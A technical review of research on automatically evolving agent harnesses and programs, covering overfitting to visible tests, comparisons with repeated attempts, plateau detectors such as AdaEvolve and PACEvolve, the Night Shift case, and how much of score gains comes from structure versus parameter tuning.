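On five further benchmarks, one of the GPT-5.6 Sol harnesses scored about 12.5 points higher on average than the starting harness. This average is misleading because most of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching through documents, while scores on the other four hardly changed. The starting harness could not shorten long tool outputs or a long history. The search added both abilities, which may be why a task with a lot of reading improved so much.

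Other studies are more positive. *HarnessBank* (2026) reports statistically significant gains on unseen tasks from all six of its benchmarks. The gain on unseen tasks was at least 65% of the gain on training tasks, and on two benchmarks it was larger. Only the design that scored best on the training tasks was tested on the unseen tasks, so selection could not inflate the test result.

*Self-Harness* (2026) reports improvements on both search and held-out tasks in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, with one model rising from 44.4% to 85.0%. But its acceptance rule is meant to block changes that improve one group of tasks at the expense of the other, so the held-out tasks seem to have influenced which changes were kept. That makes them validation tasks.

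Small test sets also make improvements hard to confirm. In *DarwinX* (2026), an evolved harness solved 68.3% of 41 held-out tasks, while Claude Code, running on the same model, solved 65.9%, a difference of one task. *HarnessCompass* (2026) uses 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its search and keeps the other 450 for testing. At a score near 70%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 41 tasks and 2 with 450.

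### Contest programs on private tests

The gap between search and held-out scores also appears when a search evolves programs. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, 2026) collected runs from four search frameworks in a dataset called EvoTrace. Ten of its problems come from programming contests, where a search gets its score from public test cases. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the winning programs on the contests' private cases.

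They count a run as overfitted if its public score rose while its private score fell. In the text, they state that two of the four frameworks overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but their own counts put three above that line:

| Framework | Runs scored | Both scores improved | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 |

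Of the 30 runs, nine improved on the private cases, nine overfitted, and 12 did not change their private score. Some of the overfitted runs lost only a few rating points, but three lost more than 200. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private rating points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although both had improved their public scores.

These are programs for one problem each, not agents. The private cases are new inputs to the same problem, whereas an agent's held-out tasks are new problems. The results show that selecting on a few visible cases can mislead a search, but the rates may not apply to agents.

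### Would more attempts have done as well?

Searching over harnesses costs money because it runs an agent on many tasks many times. A developer could instead spend that money on repeated attempts with the original harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Every method got five attempts per task. Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one, while sequential refinement revises the same solution with each attempt. Harness evolution uses AHE to revise one harness for all tasks over five rounds, while harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task. In one experiment, the methods had no test results and relied on the model's own judgement. In another, they could use test results to pick a correct solution. The table gives averages over three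 models.

| Method | Without test results | With test results, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the starting harness solved about 68% of the tasks, and harness evolution without test results did not improve on this. With test results, evolution solved 79.0% of tasks at least once, but a single attempt with an evolved harness averaged 69.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent gain came from making several attempts.

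Neither experiment quite matches how developers would use an evolved harness, because they would normally have test results during the search but not when the agent does real work. A third experiment came closer. It used AHE to evolve harnesses on 45 tasks with test results, 10 validation tasks to choose which harness to keep, and 34 new tasks to measure the outcome. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed level and one lost 1.4.

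This result is evidence against large gains, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. With 34 tasks and two runs per model, the noise in the average change is roughly 3 points. The search was also short, whereas in the *Beneath the Surface* experiments, AHE's final Terminal-Bench agents came from generations 18 and 20, and both did better than their starting agents on the test tasks.

Repeated attempts also cost money on every new task, whereas a search is a one-off expense. The searches in *Beneath the Surface* cost between $723 and $2,373, and an attempt with the starting MiniSWE harness cost about $0.78. A $1,000 search therefore costs as much as four extra attempts on each of about 320 tasks. A developer with only a few dozen tasks should probably try each one several times instead. For a developer with thousands of tasks, even a 3-point gain could justify a search if it carries over to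 those tasks.

Wang and colleagues found that harness changes clearly beat repeated attempts on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the agent must learn by playing. The agent could rewrite its memory, skills and tools during each game, and it wrote tools for jobs such as comparing successive screens and marking routes. With the same budget, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 with a fixed harness to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. But each harness only had to work for the game in which the agent wrote it, so fitting that game closely was an advantage.

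## How can a search tell that it has reached a plateau?

A flat score alone doesn't show that a search has reached a plateau. Agents may still be improving by less than the test can measure, or a fault may be preventing the search from changing them. Developers have to tell these cases apart before deciding whether to stop, change or repair the search. Most automatic detectors only track how recently the best score rose and by how much, so they can trigger a useful response but can't identify why the score is flat.

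### Why a score stops rising

The search may have reached a local optimum, a design that no small change improves, although larger changes could. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from assigning AI models to graphics chips. Refining a rule that always picks the least busy chip soon stops helping. Further progress requires treating the task as a packing problem, in which items of different sizes must fit into limited space.

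A score may stop rising because the evaluator can no longer distinguish between designs. On SpecBench, for example, visible scores were nearly perfect, so a better agent had little room to score higher. A score can also stop rising because it is as high as the problem allows. One popular test problem is to fit 26 circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii. *AdaEvolve* (2026) reports that three different search methods each reached 2.636 in at least one run. When independent methods stop at the same value, the problem itself probably sets the limit.

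A search may stall because the frozen model can't solve the remaining tasks with any harness, or because the model that writes the changes can't produce any more useful ones. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same search procedure with 15 models on eight tasks, such as planning short routes and fitting equations. A model's ability without any search only partly predicted its final result, and models with similar starting ability ended with very different results. The successful models made frequent small gains, while less successful ones made occasional jumps and then stagnated. The frequency of gains explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as starting ability did, though this comparison is somewhat circular because every gain also raises the final result. Still, a search that stalls with one model may keep improving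 with another.

Noise can hide real gains. If a child is truly 3 points better than its parent and each attempts 60 independent tasks, the child will score lower about a third of the time.

Many changes are neutral, meaning they don't change the score. A search that accepts neutral changes is still moving, and it may reach a design that is easier to improve. *When Evolution Cannot Evolve* (Golubenko, 2026) cites work by J. F. Miller on a form of genetic programming in which over 95% of a program's genes could be inactive. Changes to the inactive genes helped the search by letting it explore new variants without lowering the score.

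Finally, the settings that a search changes may never reach the running agent. In that case, nothing the search does can affect the score, however long the search runs.

### Counting failures

The simplest detector is a patience counter, which goes up by one whenever a child fails to beat the best score and returns to zero after a success. When it reaches a set limit, the search stops or changes its method. *Configuration Parameters*, the manual page of the evolutionary computation library EvoLib, lists one setting that limits the number of generations without improvement and another that sets the smallest gain that counts as an improvement.

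If 5% of children are real improvements, children are independent and the test detects every improvement, the chance of n failures in a row is 0.95ⁿ. Thirteen failures in a row have a 51% chance, so they are hardly evidence of a plateau. The chance falls below 5% only at 59 failures.

| Share of children that improve | Failures in a row with about a 50% chance | Failures in a row needed for a chance below 5% |
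|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 5% | 13 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |

Fifty-nine failures are therefore evidence that fewer than 5% of children are improvements. They don't show that improvement has ended.

The 5% error rate also applies only to one particular stretch of 59 children, and a long search contains many such stretches. If the improvement rate stays at 5% throughout a search of 1,000 children, the chance of at least one run of 59 failures is about 90%. A patience of 59 would stop the search at that run, even though the improvement rate had not fallen.

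Real searches have long gaps between accepted rewrites. AIDE² accepted them at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. A patience of 20 would have stopped the search at step 26 and missed five of the seven. A patience of 22 would have allowed all seven, but nobody could have known that number in advance. At the run's overall acceptance rate of 7%, the chance of 20 failures in a row from any given step is about 23%.

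The EvoTrace runs are also evidence against stopping early. Pelleriti and colleagues report that the typical run on a maths problem found its best program about three-quarters of the way through its 100 iterations. On contest problems, the typical run found it about halfway through.

Noise can make a patience counter stop a search too early or too late. If the test detects only half of the real improvements, the visible success rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, and it takes 119 failures instead of 59 to reach the same confidence. A child that outscores its parent by luck also resets the counter, even though nothing has improved. If this happens with 16% of the children that are worse than their parents, the chance of 20 failures in a row is only 3%, so a counter with a patience of 20 will usually miss a true plateau.

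EvoX compares the best score at the start and end of a fixed window of steps. If the gain is below a threshold, a language model writes a new search strategy, with new rules for choosing parents and deciding what kind of change to request. The stored designs stay in place. A tiny gain can reset a simple patience counter, but EvoX still changes strategy if the total gain over the window is below the threshold.

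### Adjusting the size of mutations

Ingo Rechenberg's one-fifth success rule, from the early 1970s, uses the success rate, the share of recent children that beat their parents, to decide how large the next changes should be. The search makes larger changes if the rate is above one-fifth and smaller ones if it is below.

The rule works well on a smooth slope, where tiny changes succeed about half the time and very large ones usually overshoot. A high success rate there means the changes are too small. But at a local optimum every small change fails, so the rule keeps shrinking the changes, which makes it harder to reach a better design further away.

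Rajabi and Witt (2020) proposed stagnation detection for this situation in *Self-Adjusting Evolutionary Algorithms for Multimodal Optimization*. In their setting, a design is a string of bits and a mutation flips some of them. The search counts its failures at the current mutation strength and increases the strength when the count passes a threshold. *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) explains that after enough failures, the search has very probably tried every design within a certain distance, so it loses little by looking further away.

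The required number of failures is easiest to calculate for the version in *Stagnation Detection with Randomized Local Search* (2021), where each mutation flips exactly k bits. A string of 100 bits has 100 neighbours that differ in one bit. If each mutation picks one of them at random, the chance of missing a particular neighbour u times in a row is (1 − 1/100)ᵘ. This falls below 1% after 459 failures. The numbers grow quickly with distance:

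| Bits flipped | Possible children | Failures before the chance of missing a particular child falls below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 459 |
| 2 | 4,950 | about 22,800 |
| 3 | 161,700 | about 745,000 |

There is still a small chance that the search has missed a nearby improvement and moved on to larger mutations. *Stagnation Detection in Highly Multimodal Fitness Landscapes* (2021) describes a variant that handles this by repeatedly returning to smaller mutations until it finds an improvement. Rajabi and Witt also constructed a function on which the method provably fails to find a useful mutation rate.

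These thresholds don't apply directly to agent searches, because a harness has no countable set of neighbours and a language model doesn't sample its edits uniformly at random. Even 459 evaluations would be far more than the 80 children in DGM's main run or the 99 rewrites in AIDE²'s.

A series of failed changes to one part of an agent reveals more when there are few ways to change that part. Twenty failed changes to a retry limit are good evidence that the retry limit isn't the problem, because it has few sensible values. The same number of failed memory redesigns is much weaker evidence that memory isn't the problem, because there are so many other ways to build one.

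### AdaEvolve's progress signal

The plateau detectors in AdaEvolve and PACEvolve, two systems for evolving programs, also use the size of recent gains. Both systems can divide the search into several populations, called islands, which sometimes exchange designs.

AdaEvolve keeps a progress signal G for each island. When a new program scores f′ and the island's best score so far is f*, the relative gain is

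δ = max((f′ − f*) / f*, 0)

and the signal changes to

new G = ρ × old G + (1 − ρ) × δ²

The constant ρ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how slowly old gains fade. After a failure, δ is zero, so the signal shrinks to ρ times its previous value.

The signal has three uses. First, it sets the probability that the next step explores, which is about 0.1 + 0.6 / (1 + √G). An exploring step picks a parent at random and asks the model for a different approach, while other steps refine a high-scoring program. Second, when G is at or below 0.12 on every island, a separate model call reviews the evaluator, the best program and earlier attempts, and suggests new tactics for later prompts. Third, when G is at or below 0.02 on every island, the system starts a new island from a randomly chosen stored program.

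The developers' blog post *AdaEvolve* (SkyDiscover, 2026) describes these steps in a run on the circle-packing problem. The score jumped from 0.96 to 2.44 at the first iteration, reached 2.54 by the seventh and then stalled. At iteration 15, the detector fired and the model suggested a standard numerical routine for constrained optimisation. The next program scored 2.61, and the run ended at 2.636.

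The paper doesn't give the value of ρ. If ρ was 0.9, the first jump would have raised the signal to about 0.24. The signal would then have fallen below 0.12 after seven updates with little or no gain, and below 0.02 after 24.

The published thresholds don't fit SkyDiscover's description of the new tactics very well. SkyDiscover presents them as a last resort, after responses that use fewer resources have failed. But a falling signal would trigger new tactics at 0.12, before it triggered a new island at 0.02.

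Because the gains are squared, the detector also barely responds to ordinary progress. The 2.7% gain that ended the stall adds at most 0.0007 to the signal. If the signal starts at zero, no series of gains below about 35% each can raise it above 0.12. The formula classifies an island that improves by 5% at every step as stagnant. Such gains also barely change the exploration probability, which stays close to its maximum of 0.7.

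The signal also starts at zero, so the rule as published would trigger immediately. But the paper reports a run on another problem in which the signal was near zero early on and no new island appeared, so the software presumably applies another condition.

AdaEvolve's tactics seem to help. Without them, the average score fell from 2.629 to 2.521 on circle packing and from 0.718 to 0.548 on a signal-filtering problem, with three runs per setting. The 0.718 may be too high, because the paper's main results give 0.718 as the best of three runs and 0.698 as the average, but the drop is large either way. This comparison doesn't show whether the detector triggers new tactics at good moments. To test that, researchers would have to compare it with a search that introduces new tactics at fixed intervals.

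### PACEvolve's progress signal

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve*, measure progress towards a known target. Lower scores are better in their formulas, as with an error. If the target is r and the best score falls from s_old to s_new, the relative progress is the share of the remaining gap that the search has just closed:

R = (s_old − s_new) / (s_old − r)

R is zero after a failure. The system then updates a running average called momentum:

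new m = 0.85 × old m + 0.15 × R

Momentum starts at 1, and the detector fires when it drops below 0.001. The system then either backtracks or combines the island's work with that of another island. Backtracking returns the island to an earlier state, usually one from early in the search, and removes the later history from the model's prompt. The system is more likely to backtrack when the island is ahead of the others or when all of them have made little progress. It is more likely to combine when another island is further ahead or when both have made a lot of progress.

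How long the detector waits before firing depends on how large the recent gains were. A search that never improves runs for 43 generations before the detector fires, not counting an initial period in which the system takes no action. Once momentum is close to zero, a gain that closes 10% of the gap allows 17 failures before the detector fires, and a gain that closes 1% allows only three.

If progress is steady, momentum settles at the average share of the gap closed per generation. The detector therefore tends to fire when a search closes less than 0.1% of the gap per generation. If 5% of children succeed, each success has to close about 2% of the gap to keep the search above that rate.

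A plateau detector that triggers too easily can hurt the search. Yan and colleagues tested the parts of their system on recovering an equation from data, with ten runs of 1,000 iterations per version. Adding backtracking eliminated the worst results but made the best ones slightly worse. They explain that backtracking forces the search to explore more, which leaves fewer iterations for refining good ideas. When they also let islands combine their work, the average result improved considerably.

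Agent searches have no known target to measure progress against. Zero error is a natural target when fitting an equation, but nobody knows the highest pass rate that a frozen model can reach. An increase from 50% to 52% closes 4% of the gap to a perfect score, but it closes 20% of the real gap if the model can't get beyond 60% with any harness.

Both systems also count any new best score as progress, so a lucky result on a noisy benchmark raises the signal just as a real improvement would. The signal may then fall even while the search produces better designs, because of the lock-in that Hu and Tang described.

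### How much testing does a small gain need?

A detector can't respond to gains that the test doesn't measure. To tell a design with pass rate p from one with pass rate q, the number of independent trials needed for each design is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference.

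| Pass rates | Trials per design |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 |

Few agent searches can afford enough trials to reliably detect a gain of 5 points. At DGM's prices, the 1,560 trials needed would cost about $9,100 per design. With 60 trials per design, the chance of detecting such a gain is about 8%.

Testing both designs on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed to compare them, because differences in task difficulty largely cancel out. Suppose 10% of all tasks are solved only by the better design and 5% only by the other. About 470 shared tasks are then enough to detect the 5-point difference.

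Comparing designs many generations apart also takes fewer trials. Five real gains of 2 points each add up to 10 points. Confirming each gain separately would take 9,800 trials per design, but comparing the first design with the last takes 385 per design. If a search looks flat from one generation to the next, developers should retest the current best design against a much older ancestor before concluding that nothing is improving.

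### Night Shift, a search with no effect

Golubenko's paper is a company's report on its own product. The Ukrainian company Zeltrex runs Night Shift, a system that picks software tasks from a backlog, writes the code and grades the results. An evolutionary search was supposed to improve six of the system's settings: the choice of model, the token budget, the prompt style, the number of context files, the number of times a task could continue, and the scope of the task. Golubenko reports that the search made 477 mutations over 28 generations and that none of them improved the score. The average score fell from 0.641 in the first five generations to 0.594 in the last five.

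Golubenko then read the source code and logs and found that the agent used none of the six settings the search had been changing. The program never passed four of them on to the task. For almost all tasks, another component overrode the choice of model, and a third component replaced the token budget with its own estimate.

The scoring was also faulty because parents and children worked on different tasks, and designs scored much higher on some kinds of task than on others. The average score was 0.773 on research tasks and 0.481 in one other category. A design's score therefore depended heavily on which tasks it received.

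Night Shift's plateau detector counted 13 generations without improvement. The mutation rate rose to its maximum, but larger changes to unused settings still have no effect. Golubenko says the mutation rate followed the one-fifth rule, although the classical rule would have lowered it after so many failures.

The disconnected settings don't explain why none of the 477 mutations was recorded as a success. If the settings had no effect and tasks varied in difficulty, about half of the children should have outscored their parents by chance. The absence of successes suggests that the record of improvements was wrong, or that Golubenko required more than a higher score to count a mutation as a success. The best individual score in the reported generations still rose from 0.680 to 0.905.

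One of Golubenko's tests compares the 20 highest-scoring designs with the rest and finds a highly significant difference. This can't tell us anything about the search, because picking the highest scores guarantees such a difference even if every design is identical.

### Checks for a false plateau

The easiest check is whether a setting affects behaviour. A developer can change it to an extreme value and inspect what the running agent receives and does. A token budget of 10, for example, should cut off almost every answer. If the answers look normal, something is overriding the setting. This check takes minutes and would have exposed Night Shift's main fault before the first generation.

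The developer can then run the starting agent and the current best agent several times on identical tasks. The variation between repeated runs of one agent shows how noisy the score is. Using identical tasks prevents an agent from scoring higher because its tasks were easier. If the best agent now scores well below the score that got it selected, luck probably inflated the earlier score.

To check whether selection has contributed anything, the developer can create new designs with random settings or unselected edits and test them on the same tasks as the evolved ones. Golubenko recommends this test but did not run it, and instead inferred the result from old production data. He cites Li and Talwalkar, who found that random search matched more sophisticated methods for designing neural networks when both used the same amount of computation.

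Together, these checks can narrow down the cause of a flat score:

| Finding | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Extreme values of a setting leave behaviour unchanged | The setting never reaches the agent |
| Nearly all designs, including random variants, score close to the maximum | The evaluator no longer distinguishes designs |
| Later designs beat earlier ones in repeated runs | Noise hid real gains |
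| Changes alter behaviour but not the score, although the test separates other designs | Neutral changes |
| Nearly every small change to the best design makes it worse | A local optimum |
| The same harness scores much higher with a stronger model | The frozen model's limits |

Several causes can be present at once, as in Night Shift. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because a stronger model may raise the score even when the harness could still improve.

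### Searches that repeat themselves

Counting failures relies on each child testing something new, but searches often return to code they have already discarded. Pelleriti and colleagues call this "cycling" and measured it in all 121 EvoTrace runs by checking whether each added line was identical to one that the same lineage had deleted earlier. In the median run, about 30% of added lines were. The typical re-added line came back five iterations after its deletion.

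The share of returning lines grew during the search in 118 of the 121 runs, typically by about 0.3 percentage points per iteration. Some growth would be expected even if the model's behaviour did not change, because deleted lines accumulate, so a new line is more likely to match one. Matching lines can also be trivial, such as a closing bracket or a common import, and restoring a deleted line is sometimes the right decision, for example after a failed experiment. The 30% therefore does not directly measure wasted effort.

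Cycling occurred throughout nearly every run, so it can't identify a plateau either. But it weakens the evidence from failure counts. If many of 59 failed children repeat earlier attempts, the search has tested far fewer than 59 different ideas, and the true chance of 59 failures in a row can be well above 5%.

Yan and colleagues offer one explanation for this repetition. As a search continues, the history in the model's prompt fills up with failed attempts, and the model tends to propose more ideas like them. The search can then seem stuck at a local optimum even though better designs are nearby, because the model isn't proposing them. PACEvolve therefore keeps a permanent record of rejected ideas and checks new proposals against it. A patience counter could use a similar record to count only failures that tested something new.

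## How much of a score gain comes from new structure and how much from tuning?

The most direct measurements come from searches that evolve programs for mathematical problems. Tuning a program from the middle of such a run usually did as well as continuing the search. Structure still mattered, because those programs already contained structural changes from earlier in the run.

### The tuning ceiling and the tuning gap

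Pelleriti and colleagues write a program as p = s(θ), where s is its structure and θ holds the values of its settings. If f is the score, the tuning ceiling of a structure is

ceiling(s) = the highest f(s(θ)) over all values of θ

and its tuning gap is

gap(s) = best score of the evolutionary search − ceiling(s)

A positive gap is the part of the final score that tuning s could not have reached.

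Suppose a search starts with an agent of structure A that solves 50% of its tasks. The search adds a tool for running tests, which turns A into structure B and raises the score to 60%. It then adjusts B's settings until the score is 66%. Someone later tunes both structures thoroughly and finds that A reaches at most 58% and B at most 70%.

| Question | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| How far did the search get beyond A's ceiling? | 66 − 58 | 8 |
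| How far did it get beyond B's ceiling? | 66 − 70 | −4 |
| How much did the score rise when the tool arrived? | 60 − 50 | 10 |
| How much did the tool raise the ceiling? | 70 − 58 | 12 |

Of the 16 points the search gained, 8 came from structure if we credit tuning A with everything it could have achieved, and 10 if we credit each edit with the rise it produced. The negative gap means that the search stopped before reaching the best score possible with B.

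### Which edits raise the score?

EvoTrace's 121 runs, made with five language models, cover six mathematical problems as well as the ten contest problems. Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model label all 10,479 edits with one or more of nine types:

| Edit type | What the edit does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numbers or configuration values only |
| Local refinement | Adjusts a detail inside an existing routine |
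| Architectural change | Replaces a core part of the algorithm with a different approach |
| Composition | Adds a component next to the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Produces the same behaviour at lower computing cost |
| Bug fix | Corrects a hidden fault |
| Pruning | Removes a component or phase |
| Refactor | Reorganises the code without changing its behaviour |
| External dependency | Adds or removes an outside software library |

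Tuning was the most frequent type of edit, but other types were more likely to improve on the parent. The odds of a score gain were 1.55 times as high for architectural changes as for all other edits. The corresponding odds ratios were 1.61 for efficiency edits and 3.58 for edits involving external dependencies. If 10% of other edits raised the score, these three ratios would correspond to success rates of about 15%, 15% and 28%.

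Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most score gains come from a small and rare subset of edit types. The three types above appeared in at most 1,643 edits, or 16% of the total. Even with their higher success rates, they can account for only about a quarter of the edits that raised a score. The counts therefore don't support the conclusion if it refers to the number of gains, but it could still hold for the total improvement if these types' gains were much larger than average.

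Tuning also looks better when edits are judged by whether they set a new record for the run. Tuning edits were 1.32 times as common among record-setting edits as among all edits, and 1.27 times as common in the ancestry of the final best programs. Pelleriti and colleagues again list efficiency edits as over-represented, but they don't list architectural changes. Tuning may do well on this test because searches often tune programs that already score near the top, where a small gain is enough to set a record.

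These figures show which edits accompanied gains, but not which caused them. An edit to a weak parent program has more room to raise the score, so any type of edit that searches apply mostly to weak programs will look effective. In Pelleriti and colleagues' example of adding external dependencies, the edit brought in two optimisation libraries and raised the score by 0.991. It replaced a placeholder comment asking the user to paste in a program. The parent probably contained no working program, so almost any complete program would have beaten it.

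The labels are also less clear-cut than the odds ratios make them seem. Of the edits, 67.4% had more than one label, and a common combination was a new component with some tuning. In a sample of 200 edits, the labelling model chose exactly the same labels as a human for 74.5%. The two agreed well on every type except external dependency, which had the highest odds ratio.

The amount of tuning also depends on how the model writes its edits. On one contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues measured the share of changed code lines that restored a deleted line with different numbers. For DeepSeek's reasoning model, the share was 20% when it sent a list of changes and 2% when it rewrote the whole program.

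A search can still succeed through small edits. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 models and found that the novelty of a model's proposals did not predict its final result. Novel proposals helped only while the search stayed close to solutions that already scored well. But a search that stays close to those solutions isn't necessarily just tuning parameters, because a small change to a routine can alter its structure.

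### Tuning a program from the middle of a run

To test tuning directly, Pelleriti and colleagues used EvoReplay, their software for rerunning parts of recorded searches. They took 36 intermediate programs and had a language model choose up to eight numbers in each that looked worth tuning, such as step sizes and penalty weights, and propose a range for each number.

Bayesian optimisation then searched these ranges, using a statistical model fitted to the scores so far to choose which settings to try next. Each program was evaluated 24 times, 8 with random settings and 16 with settings chosen by this method. The language model was called only once per program, compared with about 134 times in a typical full run.

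Tuning raised the scores of 22 of the 36 programs, left 8 unchanged and lowered the scores of 6. Pelleriti and colleagues also compared 15 tuned programs with the final best program from the same run, and 13 matched or beat that final program. The most extreme case was a geometry problem about placing points in a triangle. The full search reached 0.521, while tuning one of its intermediate programs reached 0.886, so the estimated tuning gap is −0.365.

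The six lower scores show that 24 evaluations can underestimate a structure's ceiling. The ceiling is at least as high as any score the structure has already reached, so in these six cases the method failed to find the original settings or any that were as good.

Luck could push the estimate the other way. Many of these programs run their own random search and may return a different answer each time, so the best of 24 runs could beat the original score even if the settings made no difference. Running the unchanged program 24 times would show how much of the improvement came from repetition.

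The 13 successes also don't show that late structural changes were worthless, because the comparison is between a tuned intermediate program and a final program that had no such tuning. Tuning the final program in the same way would settle this. If it then scored higher than the tuned intermediate program, the later structural changes did help, and the search just hadn't tuned them well. Tuning the first program in the same way would show how much the earlier structural changes contributed.

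In another experiment with EvoReplay, Pelleriti and colleagues tried to reproduce 36 record-setting programs by giving a model each one's original prompt ten times. The replays almost never recreated the same code, but a typical one reached 76% of the original score. The researchers see this as evidence that the gain is broadly reproducible, but the 76% includes the score that earlier programs had already reached. If a program raised the record from 0.90 to 1.00, a replay that reached 76% of its score would get 0.76, which is worse than the program it was meant to improve.

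### Good structures with bad settings

If a search scores each new structure only once, it may reject a good one because the model guessed its settings badly. Gallego (2026), in *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization*, calls this problem parametric aliasing. He defines a structure's shortfall, or tuning gap, as its tuning ceiling minus its score with the model's guessed settings. The tuning gap in EvoReplay is a different quantity. A search that compares untuned scores will prefer the structure with the lower ceiling whenever the other structure's shortfall is larger by more than the difference in ceilings.

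In a simulated game in which agents collect apples and share the work of cleaning a river, one structure had the worst untuned score, −0.10, but the best tuned score, 0.582. The search without tuning discarded it in favour of a structure for which Gallego reports a score of 0.480.

Gallego's remedy is a nested search. A language model proposes a structure and marks the numbers to tune, a numerical method tunes them with about 100 evaluations, and the search compares structures by their tuned scores. He compared this with a language model that changes structure and settings together, and with numerical tuning of a fixed, hand-designed program. The table shows results for the hardest version of each of three tasks.

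| Task | Language model alone | Tuning alone | Nested search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a job on cheap but unreliable computers (cost) | $126.9 | $124.4 | $120.5 |
| Copying data between cloud providers (cost) | $213.3 | $317.4 | $168.7 |
| The river-cleaning game (welfare, higher is better) | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

On the copying task, searching for a better structure helped far more than tuning. The nested search saved $149 compared with tuning alone and $45 compared with the language model alone. On the scheduling task, tuning mattered slightly more, so there is no reason to expect the same split between structure and tuning across tasks.

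The nested search is cheap when an evaluation takes seconds, but agents cost far more to test. DGM's cost was about $350 per evaluation on 60 tasks, so 100 evaluations would cost about $35,000 per structure, more than DGM's entire run.

Luck would also inflate the winning setting's score. If the pass rate is 40% and each evaluation uses a new set of 60 tasks, the best of 24 equally good settings would score about 12 points above its true pass rate. A tuning test on agents therefore needs to score the winner on held-out tasks.

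### Can language models beat classical tuning?

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared tuning with open-ended code editing on the same starting program. The comparison used autoresearch, a project by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the script that trains a small language model. Each trial trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts unseen text in bits per byte, where lower is better.

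Some methods could change only 14 settings of the script, while others could rewrite its code. Each method had 24 hours of training time and ran three times.

| Method | What it could change | Best score (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting script | – | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | All the code | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | All the code | 0.9770 |
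| TPE, a classical tuning method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

Centaur combines a classical tuning method with a language model, which is given the method's internal state and can replace its proposal in 30% of trials. Centaur reached 0.9739 without leaving the starting structure, so tuning alone can do at least that well. Opus could change anything and reached 0.9770, so this experiment gives no sign of a gain that required new structure.

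Qwen did much better with access to the code than with the 14 settings, but TPE beat both results using those same settings. The gap between Qwen's two results is therefore probably due to Qwen being poor at tuning, rather than to an advantage of changing the code. Opus and TPE effectively tied. Ferreira and colleagues state that Opus fell short of TPE, but the difference is 0.0002, and each method's results varied by about 0.002 between runs.

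Later work suggests that code editing can go further. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model working alone on autoresearch levelled off near 0.956, and that the search reached 0.934 when a statistical model predicted which edits were worth testing. Both scores are better than Centaur's, but the hardware differed, and the reported improvements imply a starting score of about 0.97 rather than Centaur's 0.991. A fair test would run Centaur from the same starting point on the same hardware.

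Letting agents edit code doesn't guarantee new ideas either. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents that edited training code combined and transferred known techniques but proposed nothing as structurally novel as the original Transformer.

### Random search as a baseline

Researchers working on neural architecture search, the automated design of neural networks, raised the same question years earlier. Li and Talwalkar (2019) argued in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that architecture search is a special case of tuning and should have to beat ordinary tuning methods. They compared specialised search methods with random choice on a standard language-modelling test scored by perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts text better.

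| Network | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Hand-designed network | 57.3 |
| The same network with tuned settings | 56.3 |
| Best network from random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| Best network from ENAS, a specialised search | 56.3 |
| Best network from DARTS, a specialised search | 55.7 |
| Best network from random search with shared weights | 55.5 |
| Hand-designed network with a different output layer | 54.4 |

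Early stopping saves computation by cutting short the training of weak candidates, and weight sharing does so by training one set of weights for all candidates. With these savings, random search matched the specialised methods. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the random search with shared weights, it reached only 56.5, so most of the differences between search methods are no larger than the variation between runs.

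Tuning a fixed network did as well as ENAS, although tuning took 13 days of processor time and the random searches took two or less. People produced the best network in the table by changing a part that the searches had kept fixed. Random choice may have done so well because specialists had already restricted the search to sensible building blocks, leaving little difference between structures.

Seven years later, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found a similar pattern in searches that evolve code. Neither of its two baselines uses scores to decide which programs to build on. One asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other repeatedly shows the model three randomly chosen programs that ran without errors and asks for a new one.

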